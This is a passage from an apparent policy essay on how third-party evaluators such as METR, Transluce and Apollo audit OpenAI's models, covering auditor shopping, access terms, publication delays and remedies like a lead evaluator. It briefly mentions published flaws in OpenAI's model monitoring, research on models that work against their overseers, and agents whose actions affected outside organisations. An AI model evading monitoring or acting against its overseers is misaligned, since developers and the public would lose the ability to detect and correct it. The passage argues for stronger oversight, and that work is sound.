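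Competition for OpenAI's money is also limited, because neither METR nor Transluce takes payment for its work there, although OpenAI covers the pilot's computing costs. Both still compete for donations and staff. METR's unfilled posts show that qualified people are scarce, but the known staff losses are mostly to developers, and competition for staff between evaluators is mainly a reasonable guess.

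METR has said it doesn't want to discourage people from starting competing organisations. It has also described developers' unwillingness to share information and access as a bigger obstacle than its own limited capacity. If that is still true, evaluators have more to gain from jointly pressing developers than from undercutting each other. More than 200 researchers jointly pressed developers in the September letter, and METR and Redwood have worked at OpenAI as a joint team.

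Evidence from other industries, such as the factory audits in Gujarat, strongly supports the prediction that developers will engage in auditor shopping, which means choosing lenient evaluators. No public case in frontier AI clearly fits this prediction. OpenAI's choice of METR counts against it, because OpenAI announced the agreement less than a month after METR and Redwood had published flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. But the assessment was smaller than the one METR had proposed, and a developer can make a strict evaluator less troublesome by giving it a narrow task. Auditor shopping would also be hard to detect, because the public rarely learns which evaluators a developer considered and rejected.

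Audit bodies may soften their terms to get in before a competitor, and this is partly documented. Apollo and Transluce both acknowledge the limits of the terms they accepted, and METR agreed to less than it had asked for. None of them has said that it feared losing its place to a competitor. They may have thought that a limited pilot was better than no access. Transluce plans a more complete assessment in early 2027, so its concessions may lead to something better.

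But the first agreements could also become the standard for later ones. OpenAI told NPR that it would use what it learned to help establish best practices across the industry. If its approved lists of interviewees become normal, a new evaluator will find it harder to ask for private interviews. Transluce will partly address this by reporting what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so the next evaluator will at least know which access to press for.

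**Competing standards.** Evaluators have AEF-1, while OpenAI has its September principles and the guide *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The documents cover partly different things, since AEF-1 concerns the conditions an evaluator works under and the playbook is largely about designing valid tests. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI, so an evaluator can apply the standard inside a company that has its own principles. Transluce has a stake in the standard, because its head of governance chairs the forum that published it.

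A conflict is more likely over publication. Constantin reports that OpenAI's September principles would give developers time to fix problems before a report comes out. A delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use. For other findings, a long delay would have much the same effect as a right to approve the report, so evaluators have good reason to resist it.

### Government institutes and private evaluators

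Government institutes and private evaluators already divide some subjects between them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), CAISI had already tested OpenAI's models for more than a year in hacking, chemistry, biology and other areas that matter for national security. OpenAI also described joint tests of its safeguards against biological misuse. The division seems sensible because governments can bring national security expertise, while groups like Apollo and METR have spent years studying models that work against their overseers.

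Government and private evaluators could help each other more than they are known to. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that in April 2026 UK AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards before OpenAI released the model. An evaluator already working inside the company might have been able to check them. In return, a government institute could examine evidence that OpenAI won't let a private evaluator publish, such as METR and Redwood's full report on monitoring.

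OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes a network of national institutes that would agree on methods and recognise trusted evidence. This could keep the institutes from all repeating one test while neglecting another. But a developer could also take its model to the least demanding institute and ask the others to accept the result. To prevent this, the network would need common minimum requirements, and members would have to remain free to repeat any test they doubted.

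### Remedies

**Shared minimum terms** would reduce the pressure on evaluators to accept weaker terms than their competitors. If every evaluator insisted on choosing its own sample of training runs, for example, a developer couldn't avoid the demand by going to another evaluator. This would also address the largest weakness in the numerical example, which is that the developer selects the material. But an evaluator can agree to a minimum in public and still accept less when a developer offers it rare inside access. The difference between METR's October proposal and its November agreement suggests that even a well-funded group will compromise. Minimum terms would work better if a regulator or an auditor's licence required them.

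Evaluators should also leave room to ask for more than the minimum. Otherwise, a developer could treat the agreed list as the most it ever has to provide, and evaluators would have weakened their own position.

Pooling findings would let evaluators connect problems they found separately. For example, METR might notice a seemingly minor gap in OpenAI's monitoring, while Apollo finds a rare behaviour that the monitoring would miss because of that gap. METR's four-company exercise is a partial precedent, because METR combined private findings about rival companies in one public report. The evaluators could exchange full reports on OpenAI's premises. Goodfire's findings would be especially useful to the other evaluators, because those findings otherwise go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

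Three teams that read each other's drafts too early may start looking in the same places, which would remove much of the benefit of having three. Each team could write down its own conclusions before they exchange reports.

A common incident register would record what happened, which model and test environment were involved, who noticed, and how long it took them to notice. Developers now do much of this work themselves. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' activities and notifying organisations whose systems they affected. Those organisations may learn what they need from the notifications, but this process doesn't let outsiders compare incidents at different companies.

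A register of incidents could have helped reveal that several companies had trouble with the same testing firm, since each company would otherwise know mainly about its own case. The register would need a common definition of an incident. California's 80 incidents at OpenAI and METR's 44 from several developers are not comparable because nobody applied the same rule to both. Companies would also have a reason to report less if every entry could become evidence in a lawsuit. Letting them report near misses confidentially would help, alongside public summaries of serious cases and an outside body that can check developers' logs for unreported cases.

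**A lead evaluator** would be responsible for the overall judgment, as a group auditor is in financial auditing. When a multinational has subsidiaries in 30 countries, local firms may audit some of them, but one group auditor directs the work and signs the opinion on the whole group. A lead evaluator at OpenAI would check that the specialists were examining the right models, look for subjects that nobody was covering, and say whether the safety case was sound as a whole.

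Appointing a lead evaluator is the best remedy for the gaps at OpenAI, but it brings back the danger of depending on one body. A lenient lead evaluator could steer the specialists away from awkward subjects. It should therefore have no power to edit or block their reports, and someone other than OpenAI's management should appoint it, most obviously the Safety and Security Committee. The agreements with the attorneys general already entitle the non-profit to the staff it reasonably needs, so the committee could ask for a lead evaluator without waiting for a new law.
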